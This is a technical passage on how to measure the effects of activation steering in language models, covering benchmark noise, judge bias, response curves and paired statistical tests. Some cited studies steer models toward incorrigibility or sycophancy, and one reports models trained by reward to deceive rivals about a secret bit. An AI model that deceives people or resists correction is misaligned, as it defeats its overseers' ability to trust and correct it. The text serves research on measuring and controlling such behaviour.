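At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural gain, so almost all the failures came from the benchmarks. Some of these failures may reflect sampling noise rather than damage from steering. Suppose a push changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then about 0.6 points, which puts the lower bound roughly 1 point below zero, so a harmless push would fail each benchmark about half the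 time. Raj also suggests that the statistical bounds may explain part of the low survival rate.

The budget limited losses only on the three benchmarks. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though with only 64 problems per condition, the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. A model can therefore stay within budget while getting noticeably worse at arithmetic.

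### Probabilities, choices and judged text

Raj's gains are changes in the probability of a fixed answer, which is a very sensitive outcome. In a constructed example, a push raises the probability of the target answer from 0.60 to 0.63 on average, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.05. The number of prompts needed to make the average change two standard errors from zero depends on the measure:

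| Measure | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Probability of the target answer | 11 |
| One sampled answer per prompt and condition | about 2,100 |
| Most probable answer | No number is enough if every probability stays above 0.5 |

Sampling turns a probability of 0.63 into a yes or no, and the randomness of the draws obscures the shift caused by steering. Always taking the most probable answer removes that randomness, but it also hides every change that does not cross 0.5. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that in Qwen3-14B, the effect on the logit gap carried over to an independent set of questions, but the effect on the accuracy of the model's choices did not.

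For free text, the outcome is usually a score from a judge, another language model that applies a rubric to the answer. Whole-number scores hide small shifts. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, reduced this problem by calculating the expected score from the judge's probabilities for each score from 1 to 4. If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the expected score is 2.4. Moving 0.05 of probability from 2 to 3 raises it to 2.45, while the most probable score stays at 2. With 96 prompts and 20 answers to each, they could detect effects as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points.

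A probability over two fixed answers is precise, but it may not predict what the model writes. Raj tested three behaviours on 24 open-ended prompts each, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 4. The averages over the four models were:

| Behaviour | Negative push | Unsteered | Positive push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

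Only sycophancy rose with steering in one direction and fell with steering in the other. Hallucination increased in both directions, as one would expect if steering made the model less accurate. Scoring fixed answers is a good way to detect a small effect, but a claim about what a model writes requires scoring the text it generates.

### Bias in judge models

A judge that can tell which answers were steered may score them accordingly, so it should receive the answers in random order, with nothing that identifies the condition. The prompt also should not reveal what the experimenter hopes to find, because this can bias even a judge that is blind to the condition. Jalal-Kamali gave six judge models each answer with a note on what the test item was meant to probe. On a sample of 216 answers, repeating the judging with the note reproduced 96.3% of the original labels, and repeating it without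 the note reproduced 86.6%, a gap of 9.7 points. The gap was 16.7 points in the category with the finest distinctions between labels, where judges had the least other information to rely on.

Models may also favour their own writing when they act as judges. Jalal-Kamali excluded each model's verdict on its own answers from the majority vote. Judges disagreed with the majority about as often on their own answers as on other models' answers, with gaps between −6.1 and +4.6 points and no consistent direction. The exclusion missed Llama's votes on its own steered answers because those answers were listed under new names, but recalculating without Llama's votes changed each rate by at most 2 points. Self-preference is a smaller problem in a steering experiment than in a comparison of models, because the same model writes both the steered and unsteered answers. It can still bias the results if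 steering makes the text less like the judge's own.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Ong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the scores of their Gemma judge and those of a judge from the Qwen family, but blind human ratings reproduced the Gemma judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 behaviours. Luo and colleagues rejected an automatic judge after comparing it with three human raters. Its macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the categories, was 0.56 out of 1. Before relying on a judge, an experimenter should have people rate a sample of steered and unsteered answers, and check the judge's errors separately for each condition. Errors that lower both sets of scores equally don't change the difference between them, but errors confined to the steered answers can make steering appear to have an effect when it has none.

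Length causes a related problem, since judges tend to prefer longer answers and steering often changes answer length. Ong and colleagues measured side effects on 67 behaviours and found that length accounted for at most 19% of these side effects. Researchers can check for a length effect by comparing scores among answers of similar length. But if steering makes a model more helpful by making it explain more, this adjustment removes part of the real effect, so the scores are worth reporting both with and without it.

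### Truncated and broken answers

Some differences in answer length come from the experimental setup. Jalal-Kamali found that a shared token limit had cut off some models' answers, because several providers count hidden reasoning toward it. Jalal-Kamali then raised the limit, confirmed that every answer had ended naturally, and judged the affected answers again. A steered model that rambles can hit such a limit more often than the baseline.

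Discarding broken answers can make steering seem to improve truthfulness when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 70 easy questions truthfully 80% of the time and 30 hard ones 20% of the time, for an average of 62%. Steering doesn't change its truthfulness on the easy questions but turns every answer to a hard question into gibberish. If the experimenter drops the broken answers, the steered score is 80%, an apparent gain of 18 percentage points. Dropping the same questions from the baseline removes the false gain, but the result then applies only to questions that the model can still answer under steering.

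Raj followed this paired approach. If an answer failed to end within 4,096 tokens, Raj removed the negative, unsteered and positive answers to that prompt together. This affected only 12 of 288 sets, but all 12 were from Llama 3.1, and seven of those came from the 24 prompts under the negative refusal push. If the remaining 17 prompts averaged 2.0 on the 0-to-4 scale, the average for all 24 could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. Reporting this range, along with the number of broken answers at each dose, lets readers see how much the result depends on the missing data.

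Ong and colleagues limited each axis to steering strengths that produced no broken text. This avoids missing answers, but the permitted range can differ between axes, so they report each effect over the full range for its axis.

### A changed ability or a changed willingness

Even accurate scores can be misleading if they cover only cases in which the behaviour is desirable. Suppose a push makes a model call a tool more often when it needs one. The model may have become better at recognising those cases, or it may simply call tools more often, whether it needs them or not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It uses the hit rate H, the share of cases calling for action in which the model acts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of the other cases in which it acts anyway:

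d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. It is the same measure as the d′ used earlier for activations, but estimated from the model's choices. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to act, and is positive for a cautious model and negative for one that acts readily.

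| Constructed case | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50% | 16% | 67% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| More willing to act | 84% | 50% | 67% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Better at telling cases apart | 69% | 7% | 81% | 1.97 | 0.49 |

The second row looks better than the third if hits are the only measure. Accuracy alone, with equal numbers of each kind of case, would not show the change between the first two rows.

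Dong and colleagues used these measures to study when models act. They wrote 1,880 questions that keep the tool the same and change the situation, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They fitted a probe to each model's own "Yes" and "No" answers and used the probe's weights as the axis. They then steered five models on a separate benchmark, When2Call, in which the model decides whether to call a tool. Half of the benchmark's 600 test cases required a tool call.

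| Model | Calls: unsteered | Calls: steered | c: unsteered | c: steered | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 29% | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 37% | 55% | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five models became more willing to act, and none became much more accurate. d′ stayed stable partly because Dong and colleagues considered only doses that kept it within 25% of its unsteered value. They also chose the doses on the same 600 cases they used to measure the effect. When they chose the dose on one half of the cases and measured the effect on the other, the shift toward acting persisted in every model except Phi-4.

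In Qwen3.5-27B, the shift was no larger than the shifts from random directions of the same length. Of 16 models, 11 became significantly more willing to act, but only four of them also met three further criteria: the shift was at least three times as large as under any control direction, it grew steadily with dose, and at least half of it remained after removing the directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

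Dong and colleagues also compared steering with adding a constant to the log-odds of one answer. They used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the sign and size of each intervention. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, adding the constant was at least as accurate as steering. The comparison is a useful control for any experiment with fixed answers, because it shows whether steering does more than favour a particular word.

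A preference for the word "Yes" is also different from a willingness to act. To separate them, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. For each wording, they measured the strength of evidence at which the model becomes as likely to act as not. The average of the two thresholds measures reluctance to act, and half their difference (normal minus reversed) measures the preference for "No". A model with a threshold of 3 under the normal wording and −4 under the reversed wording has a reluctance of −0.5 and a preference for "No" of 3.5, so it looks cautious under the normal wording only because it tends to say "No". Four of the 16 models they tested fitted this pattern, including Qwen3.5-27B.

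The reversed wording, in which "Yes" means not acting, was tested on copies trained to imitate the steered models' answers, not on the steered models themselves. In the copy of Qwen3-8B, the rate of acting rose by 30 points under the normal wording and fell by 11 under the reversed one, so most of the change was a preference for "Yes". That preference did not explain all of the change, because on two benchmarks without a "Yes" answer, a second copy trained only to favour "Yes" shifted towards acting half to three quarters as much as the first.

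## How the effect changes with the sign and size of the push

A response curve gives the average outcome y(k) at every dose k, from the strongest push toward the negative end of the axis to the strongest push toward the positive end. The baseline is y(0). A single slope cannot fully describe the curve, because real curves flatten and sometimes reverse direction, and equal pushes in opposite directions often have unequal effects.

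### The part that reverses and the part that does not

At any size of push, the effect splits into a part that changes sign with the push and a part that stays the same:

antisymmetric part: A(k) = (y(+k) − y(−k)) / 2

symmetric part: S(k) = (y(+k) + y(−k)) / 2 − y(0)

The change from baseline is S + A at dose +k and S − A at dose −k. Panickssery and colleagues' scores for Llama 2 13B Chat, from the first section, split as follows:

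| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

Most of the effect on corrigibility reverses with the sign. Most of the effect on sycophancy does not.

The outcome moves in opposite directions at +k and −k only if the antisymmetric part, A, is larger in absolute value than the symmetric part, S. A can be above zero even when only one of the two pushes has an effect. Suppose a push of −k turns so much text into gibberish that the score falls by 20 points, while a push of +k does nothing. Then A is 10 and S is −10, and A comes entirely from the damage at −k.

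A large antisymmetric part rules out the explanation that any push of this size has the same effect. It does not show that the axis represents the property, because pushes along random directions usually produce some antisymmetric effect too.

The symmetric part is harder to interpret because general damage produces one, and so does an outcome that starts near the top or bottom of its scale. Even when the symmetric part is zero, the text may be damaged in ways the score doesn't measure.

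S is also noisier than A, because the baseline cancels out of A but not out of S. If the three averages have equal errors and are equally correlated, the standard error of S is √3, or about 1.7, times that of A. An experiment can therefore be large enough to establish a reversal but too small to establish a symmetric part.

### Ceilings and floors

Suppose a push adds 1 to the log-odds of the target answer, log(p/(1 − p)), and the opposite push subtracts 1. In this constructed example, the push does no damage and is equally strong in both directions, yet its effect on the probability depends on the baseline:

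| Baseline | After −1 | After +1 | A (points) | S (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 23.2% | 9.6 | +3.6 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 0 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 96.1% | 9.6 | −3.6 |

From a baseline of 90%, equal pushes in opposite directions lower the probability by 13 points or raise it by only 6. This difference in size comes entirely from the probability scale. In log-odds the two changes are equal and opposite, so the effect has no symmetric part.

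In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering toward incorrigibility had a strong effect, and steering toward corrigibility had a weaker one. They attribute the difference to the models already being highly corrigible without steering. In Llama 2 13B Chat, which started near the middle of the corrigibility scale at 0.57, steering toward corrigibility had the stronger effect, so the behaviour alone does not determine which direction is stronger.

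However, the scale may not fully explain the unequal effect. Anderson and colleagues normally score steering by the difference between the two answers' logits, which has no upper limit. If the effect is unequal on that score too, the model's own response must flatten toward the corrigible end.

They dealt with the imbalance by making incorrigibility the positive end. They then chose the largest steering strength between −2 and 2 at which the score was still rising steadily. This suited their aim of finding out how corrupted examples weaken a vector that works well. The same choice would hide the weaker direction in a study of whether an axis works in both directions.

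### What theory predicts about strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the shape of the response curve for a very simple language model. They make four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into separate concepts, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token has one probability after any context from its own concept, and a lower one after any other context.
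- The model has no attention or layers. It assigns a vector to each context, and a matrix turns that vector into logits.
- Training is perfect, so the model's probabilities match those in the data.

The steering vector is the difference between the mean vectors of contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that do not. Under these assumptions, the probability of token z at dose α is proportional to

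p(z) × exp(αM(z))

where p(z) is its unsteered probability and M(z) is its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. M is above zero for every token in the target concept, and zero or below for every other token.

A token gains probability while its M is above the average M of the model's output, and loses probability once the average rises above its M. In a constructed example, the target concept is happiness and has two tokens, "happy" with M = 1 and "joyful" with M = 2. All other tokens have M = 0.

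| α | "happy" | "joyful" | Target concept | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 6.0% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 34.0% | 25.1% | 59.1% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 87.2% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 82.4% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" rises, then falls as "joyful" displaces it. The probability of the whole concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve that levels off near its ceiling. An experimenter who tracked only "happy" would therefore wrongly conclude that the push stops working above α = 2. The curve's midpoint depends on the baseline probability, so the size of push needed to reach it can differ between prompts, and perhaps between chat and agent settings.

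A push of +2 raises the target's probability by 48.1 points, and a push of −2 lowers it by 9.5 points. The antisymmetric part is then A = 28.8 and the symmetric part is S = +19.3, so the symmetric part can be large without any damage.

The theory also allows the outcome to fall in both directions. If a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, other tokens displace it when the push is large enough in either direction. The paper describes the concept's probability as returning to its unsteered value, but under the paper's formula it falls to zero. So a score can drop under both signs because the axis mainly represents something else.

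#### The cost near a dose of zero

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the overall cost of steering by the cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. For small doses, it rises by approximately

½ α² × Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the model would predict, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat. The benefit does have such a term. In the constructed example:

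| α | Rise in target probability (points) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.0027 |

Doubling the push roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the disruption to the model. To this approximation, the disruption is the same for both signs, so any harm it does to the outcome should appear mainly in the symmetric part, the change that both signs share.

The paper's conclusion that steering necessarily degrades performance holds for a perfectly trained model on its own training data. But a chat model was trained further for other purposes, so it is not at the minimum of its loss on web text, and a slight push in the right direction could reduce that loss.

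#### The limit at large doses

The simple model leaves out normalisation, which real transformers apply before the final matrix. Normalisation rescales the activation to a standard size, whatever its original length. When αv is much longer than the rest of the activation, almost nothing but the direction of v remains after rescaling. If the experimenter pushes every token, the logits therefore approach

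LN(±v)Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation and W is the output matrix. The prompt does not appear in this expression. At a large enough dose, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked, and both the outcome and the loss level off. A plateau in the response curve can therefore mean that the property has reached its ceiling, or that the model no longer responds to the prompt. Reading a few answers at that dose is enough to distinguish the two.

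Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. At every steering strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to label each answer, which gave them a measure of how often the concept appeared. They also measured the loss on a million tokens of web text.

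The loss was U-shaped around zero in every model and levelled off at large doses. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, the most probable token over some range of doses was a punctuation mark, such as a hyphen or full stop, and the answers broke down. The simple model does not predict this, because its target concept never loses probability as the dose rises. A curve that turns back therefore indicates an effect outside the theory.

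They suggest finding the size of push at which the text clearly breaks down, then choosing the best smaller push that keeps the loss within a set limit. Researchers who push in both directions need to find the breakdown point separately for each sign.

### The steerability slope

Many studies reduce the response curve to one number. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition at seven multipliers λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. At each one, they averaged the gap m between the logits of the matching and opposing answers. Steerability is the slope of the least-squares line through the seven averages:

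steerability = Σ λ m(λ) / Σ λ²

This short form holds because the multipliers average zero. It also reveals a limitation. Adding the same amount to m at +λ and at −λ leaves the sum unchanged, so the slope depends only on the antisymmetric part and ignores the symmetric part completely. Four constructed curves show the consequences:

| Curve | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
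| Straight line | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Only positive pushes work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both signs lower the score | −4.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Strong effect that turns back | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Three very different curves have a slope of 1. In one of them, no push in either direction raises the score. The last curve has the strongest response at ±0.5 but a slope of zero, because the response reverses at the large multipliers, which count most in the sum. The slope summarizes a curve well only when the curve is nearly straight, so it should be reported with the curve itself or with A and S at each dose.

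Averaging over questions also hides variation. Tan and colleagues calculated a slope for each question in 40 data sets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. In several data sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. In some, the slopes formed two clusters, and few questions in either cluster had a slope near the average.

Part of this variation came from how the answers were presented. The models were easier to steer toward the matching answer when it had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Which letter made steering easier differed between data sets, even though each letter marked the matching answer equally often in the examples used to compute the vectors. The antisymmetric part of an effect can therefore depend on the answer format as well as the behaviour, and comparing the slopes for each letter would reveal this.

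### Steering stories toward and away from social events

Jung and colleagues measured a response curve on free text, with enough controls to examine both parts. They gave OLMo 3.1 32B the same request every time, "Write a long story". Another language model then identified and labelled the main events in each story. An event counted as social if it changed a relationship or social structure, for example by creating an alliance or altering someone's status. They calculated the percentage of each story's events that were social, then averaged it over stories.

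The axis came from a probe that predicts, at the end of one event, whether the next will be social. For each of six push sizes (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32σ), the researchers generated stories under four conditions: no push, a push toward social events, a push away from them, and a push of the same size along one random direction perpendicular to the axis. Each condition used the same 100 random seeds at every size, for 2,400 stories in total.

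| | 16σ | 32σ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social events, no push | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| Pushed toward | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| Pushed away | 15.1% | 8.3% |
| Random direction | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Change when pushed toward (points) | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Change when pushed away (points) | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Antisymmetric part | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Symmetric part | −3.6 | −3.3 |

The 95% intervals for all four changes are far from zero. At 16σ, for example, the interval is 12.45 to 21.88 for the push toward social events and −28.89 to −19.84 for the push away from them. Pushes of 1σ and 2σ had no clear effect, the results at 4σ were borderline, and at 8σ only the push away from social events clearly changed their share. Doubling the push from 16σ to 32σ increased the antisymmetric part by only 42%, so the curve was flattening.

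The researchers chose OLMo after a pilot with 30 seeds, in which it responded in both directions and Gemma did not. The main experiment's 100 seeds include those 30, so it extends the pilot and is not an independent replication.

#### Why the downward push was stronger

Pushing away from social events changed their share more than pushing toward them did. A floor or ceiling would produce the opposite imbalance, because a share that starts at 40% has more room to rise than to fall. The imbalance is even greater in log-odds, where a 16σ push toward social events changed their share by +0.69 and a 16σ push away changed it by −1.30.

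The imbalance may arise because disturbing the model in itself makes its stories less social. Pushing along the random direction changed the share by −6.58 points at 16σ and −7.81 at 32σ. Relative to the random condition instead of the unsteered one, the changes at 16σ are +23.70 and −17.78 points. In log-odds, they are +0.98 and −1.01, almost equal in size. The imbalance at 32σ also shrinks but doesn't vanish.

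This explanation is tentative because the researchers pushed along only one random direction, and only one way. The −6.58 points therefore combine the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of that direction's effect, which pushing the other way would separate. The symmetric part of the real effect is also uncertain. If the conditions at 16σ have equal errors and correlations, its standard error is about 2 points, so −3.6 is compatible with both zero and the random direction's −6.58. The antisymmetric part is 20.7, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it is clearly different from zero.

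#### What the push cost

At +32σ, 8 of the 100 stories had disruptive repetition, 5 were incoherent and 7 had no main events, with some overlap. At −32σ, one story was incoherent and one had no main events. The pattern reversed at 16σ, where the positive push caused none of these problems and the negative push produced 3 incoherent stories and 4 with no main events.

The researchers kept every story and scored those without events as zero. This choice is cautious for the positive push because it lowers that condition's average, but it also creates a symmetric part. At 32σ, 92 seeds produced events under all four conditions. For these seeds, the social share was 40.5% unsteered, 72.3% pushed toward and 8.6% pushed away, which gives an antisymmetric part of 31.8 and a symmetric part of −0.1. The whole symmetric part at 32σ may therefore come from stories without events. At 16σ, the same restriction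 leaves a symmetric part of −2.9, so stories without events explain little of it there. Steering affects which seeds remain, so these figures are only a check on the main results.

At +32σ, the average story had 4.83 social events, up from 3.67 unsteered, while its total number of events fell from 9.12 to 6.64. Social events rose by 32% in number but by 64% as a share of all events, so much of the increase in share came from stories having fewer other events. At −32σ, the total hardly changed, but the number of social events fell to 0.77.

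The push also affected the other two types of event, internal events (such as a character's realisation or decision) and changes in the story's physical world. Both types could overlap with social events.

| Type of event at 32σ | Pushed toward social | Pushed away | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | −16.09 | +15.70 | −15.9 | −0.2 |
| Physical world | −24.46 | +4.01 | −14.2 | −10.2 |

Internal events responded almost equally in the two directions. The share of physical events fell sharply under one sign but did not clearly rise under the other, although its antisymmetric part is nearly as large as that of internal events. Pushing along the axis changes the whole mix of events, not just the share of social events.

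#### Gemma

In the pilot, Gemma 4 31B wrote 30 stories per condition. Its probe predicted social events about as well as OLMo's, but steering along its axis never produced a reversal.

| Dose | Change, pushed toward | Change, pushed away | A | S | Incoherent stories (toward / away) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | +0.5 | +1.6 | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0 / 0 of 30 |
| 8σ | −11.7 | −13.9 | +1.1 | −12.8 | 22 / 29 of 30 |
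| 16σ | −23.7 | −23.7 | 0 | −23.7 | 30 / 30 of 30 |

At 8σ, both changes are statistically significant, but nearly all of the effect is symmetric because of the incoherent stories. At 16σ, no story had any events, so every score was zero and the symmetric part is the negative of the baseline.

A dose between 4σ and 8σ might work, but with only 30 stories per condition, a reversal of a few points would have been hard to detect even there. This axis failed at the doses and layer tested, but it might still be possible to steer Gemma toward social events with a different axis, dose or layer.

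### When a larger push has less effect

The effect can also change direction as the push grows, without such an obvious collapse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from Gemma 2 9B's activations in both situations, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction at layer 32 while the model answered rivals. The doses are multiples of the median length of an activation at that layer. The percentages below cover the 504 rival trials in which the true bit was 1.

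| Dose | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| −1.37 | 36.5% |
| −0.69 | 36.7% |
| 0 | 41.9% |
| +0.69 | 52.4% |
| +1.37 | 43.1% |

The share of truthful answers rises up to a dose of +0.69, then loses most of its gain. The antisymmetric part is 7.8 points at a dose of 0.69 and 3.3 points at twice that dose. An experimenter who tested only the largest doses would find a weak effect and might conclude that the axis hardly matters. Jayabahu attributes the fall to the usual degradation under large pushes. That is plausible for a push longer than the activation, but the fall alone is not enough to confirm it.

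Other runs in the study show how floors and saturation can hide an effect. A version of Gemma trained by reward to deceive rivals never told them the truth, so a negative push could not lower its rate of truthful answers. Qwen2.5 14B, trained the same way, still gave no truthful answers at a positive dose of 1.09, but at 2.18 it answered truthfully on 57% of the trials where the true bit was 1. A flat response at small doses may therefore mean only that the model starts far out on the lower tail of an S-shaped curve.

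Saturation can also make a weak axis look as good as a strong one. At layer 24 of Gemma, Jayabahu compared the original probe's direction with that of a probe trained only on ally trials. Changing the push from -0.46 to +0.46 changed the truthful rate on trials with a true bit of 1 by 43 points along the original direction and 98 points along the ally-only direction. At pushes of 0.92 and above, both directions moved the rate from 0 to 100%. Comparing axes therefore requires pushes small enough that neither saturates.

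At those saturating doses, averaging over all rival trials would also have hidden the push's effect. A positive push made the model report 1 every time, and a negative push made it report 0 every time, so its answers were always true when that bit was correct and always false otherwise. Since the two bits were about equally common, overall truthfulness would be near 50% under either sign, up from 21% without steering. That would look like a symmetric gain in honesty with no antisymmetric part. Splitting the results by the correct answer shows that the effect on truthfulness reverses with the sign of the push, and that at these doses the push controls which bit the model reports, not whether it tells the truth.

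## Testing whether a small, consistent shift is real

A small difference between the average outcomes at two doses may be due to chance. An experimenter's ability to tell depends largely on whether the analysis compares each prompt's outcome at one dose with the same prompt's outcome at the other.

### Why pairing matters

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 200 prompts unsteered and again at a dose of +2. The probability it gives to the truthful answer is 0.02 higher on average when it is steered. This probability has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts in both conditions, because some questions are much easier than others. The difference between the steered and unsteered probabilities for each prompt has a standard deviation of only 0.08.

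| Analysis | Standard error of the shift | t | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | √(0.30²/200 + 0.30²/200) = 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Paired | 0.08/√200 = 0.0057 | 3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.009 to 0.031 |

Here t is the shift divided by its standard error. Both conditions used the same prompts, so variation in prompt difficulty cannot explain the shift. The unpaired analysis ignores this pairing and counts that variation as noise. An unpaired experiment would need about 28 times as many prompts to match the paired experiment's precision.

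Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation between the two standard errors:

SE²(paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the outcomes under conditions A and B. In the constructed case r is 0.96. When the two conditions have equal spread, pairing reduces the variance of the shift by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third for that correlation, which does not follow from the formula.)

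*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reports paired and unpaired tests side by side. In one comparison of 99 pairs, whose scores had a correlation of 0.51, the p-value was 0.046 unpaired and 0.0056 paired. The correlation between steered and control scores was 0.59 at a low dose, 0.14 at a high dose and 0.02 at an extreme one, presumably because strong steering overrides whatever made the scores differ before. Pairing therefore helps most when steering is weak, which is also when shifts are likely to be small.

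Using the same random seed in both conditions can raise the correlation further, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Once steering changes one sampled token, the two answers continue from different text, and the shared seed no longer keeps them similar.

### Two standardised effect sizes

Dividing the shift by a standard deviation gives an effect size without units, but there are two standard deviations to choose from:

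d = 0.02 / 0.30 = 0.07

d_z = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The unpaired effect size, d, compares the shift with the variation between prompts. If the outcomes are normally distributed, a steered answer to one random prompt scores higher than an unsteered answer to another about 52% of the time. Someone who read the answers without knowing which ones shared a prompt would hardly notice the effect of steering.

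The paired effect size, d_z, is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shift across prompts, so it measures how consistent the shift is. A d_z of 0.25 means that the shift is positive on about 60% of prompts, again assuming a normal distribution. For n prompts, the paired t statistic is t = d_z × √n.

When the two conditions have equal standard deviations, d_z = d / √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between paired scores. The two measures are therefore equal at r = 0.5, but d_z is about 3.5 times d at r = 0.96. If a paper reports only "an effect size of 0.25", readers cannot tell whether the change is noticeable or tiny but fairly consistent.

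### Testing the differences

Paired tests start from one difference per prompt. The nine constructed differences from the first section are 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, −1, 1, 0 and 2, and their mean is 1.

A **paired t-test** checks whether the mean difference is large compared with its standard error. Here t = 1/0.41 = 2.4 and p = 0.04. The test assumes that the prompts are independent and that the mean would follow a roughly normal distribution if we repeated the experiment. With 200 prompts, the second assumption usually holds even if the individual differences are skewed, but with nine, the differences themselves need to be roughly bell-shaped.

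A **sign-flip permutation test** measures how often random signs would produce a mean this far from zero. If the push does nothing, the labels "steered" and "unsteered" are interchangeable, and a difference of +3 could equally have been −3. Seven of the nine differences are not zero, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign their signs. The observed total is 9. The total is 9 or more if all seven are positive or if only one of the four 1s is negative, which gives five assignments. Another five give −9 or less, so p = 10/128 = 0.078. With 200 prompts there are too many combinations to list, so a program flips the signs at random several thousand times and applies the permutation formula used earlier for control directions.

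The **Wilcoxon signed-rank test** checks whether the upward changes outrank the downward ones. It ranks the nonzero differences by absolute size, with ties sharing an average rank. The four 1s each get 2.5, the two 2s each get 5.5 and the 3 gets 7. The single negative difference has a rank of 2.5, and the positive ranks add up to 25.5. The same ten sign patterns are at least this lopsided, so p is again 0.078.

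The **sign test** compares the number of prompts that move up with the number that move down. Six of the seven nonzero differences are positive, which gives p = 0.125. If 120 of the 200 prompts in the larger example moved up and 80 moved down, p would be about 0.006. This is weaker evidence than the paired t-test gives, because the sign test ignores how far each prompt moved.

A **paired bootstrap** estimates how much the mean would vary with other prompts of the same kind. It draws nine differences at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, and records their mean. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the means as an interval. Here the interval is about 0.2 to 1.8, narrower than the t-test's 0.06 to 1.94 because the bootstrap understates the uncertainty when there are few prompts. Each draw has to keep a prompt's steered and unsteered outcomes together, because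 drawing them separately would bring back the unpaired standard error.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it is useful for more complicated quantities. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures an effect as a ratio of two average changes, which has no equally simple standard error. It computes its confidence intervals from 2,000 paired bootstrap resamples of 64 new prompts per model.

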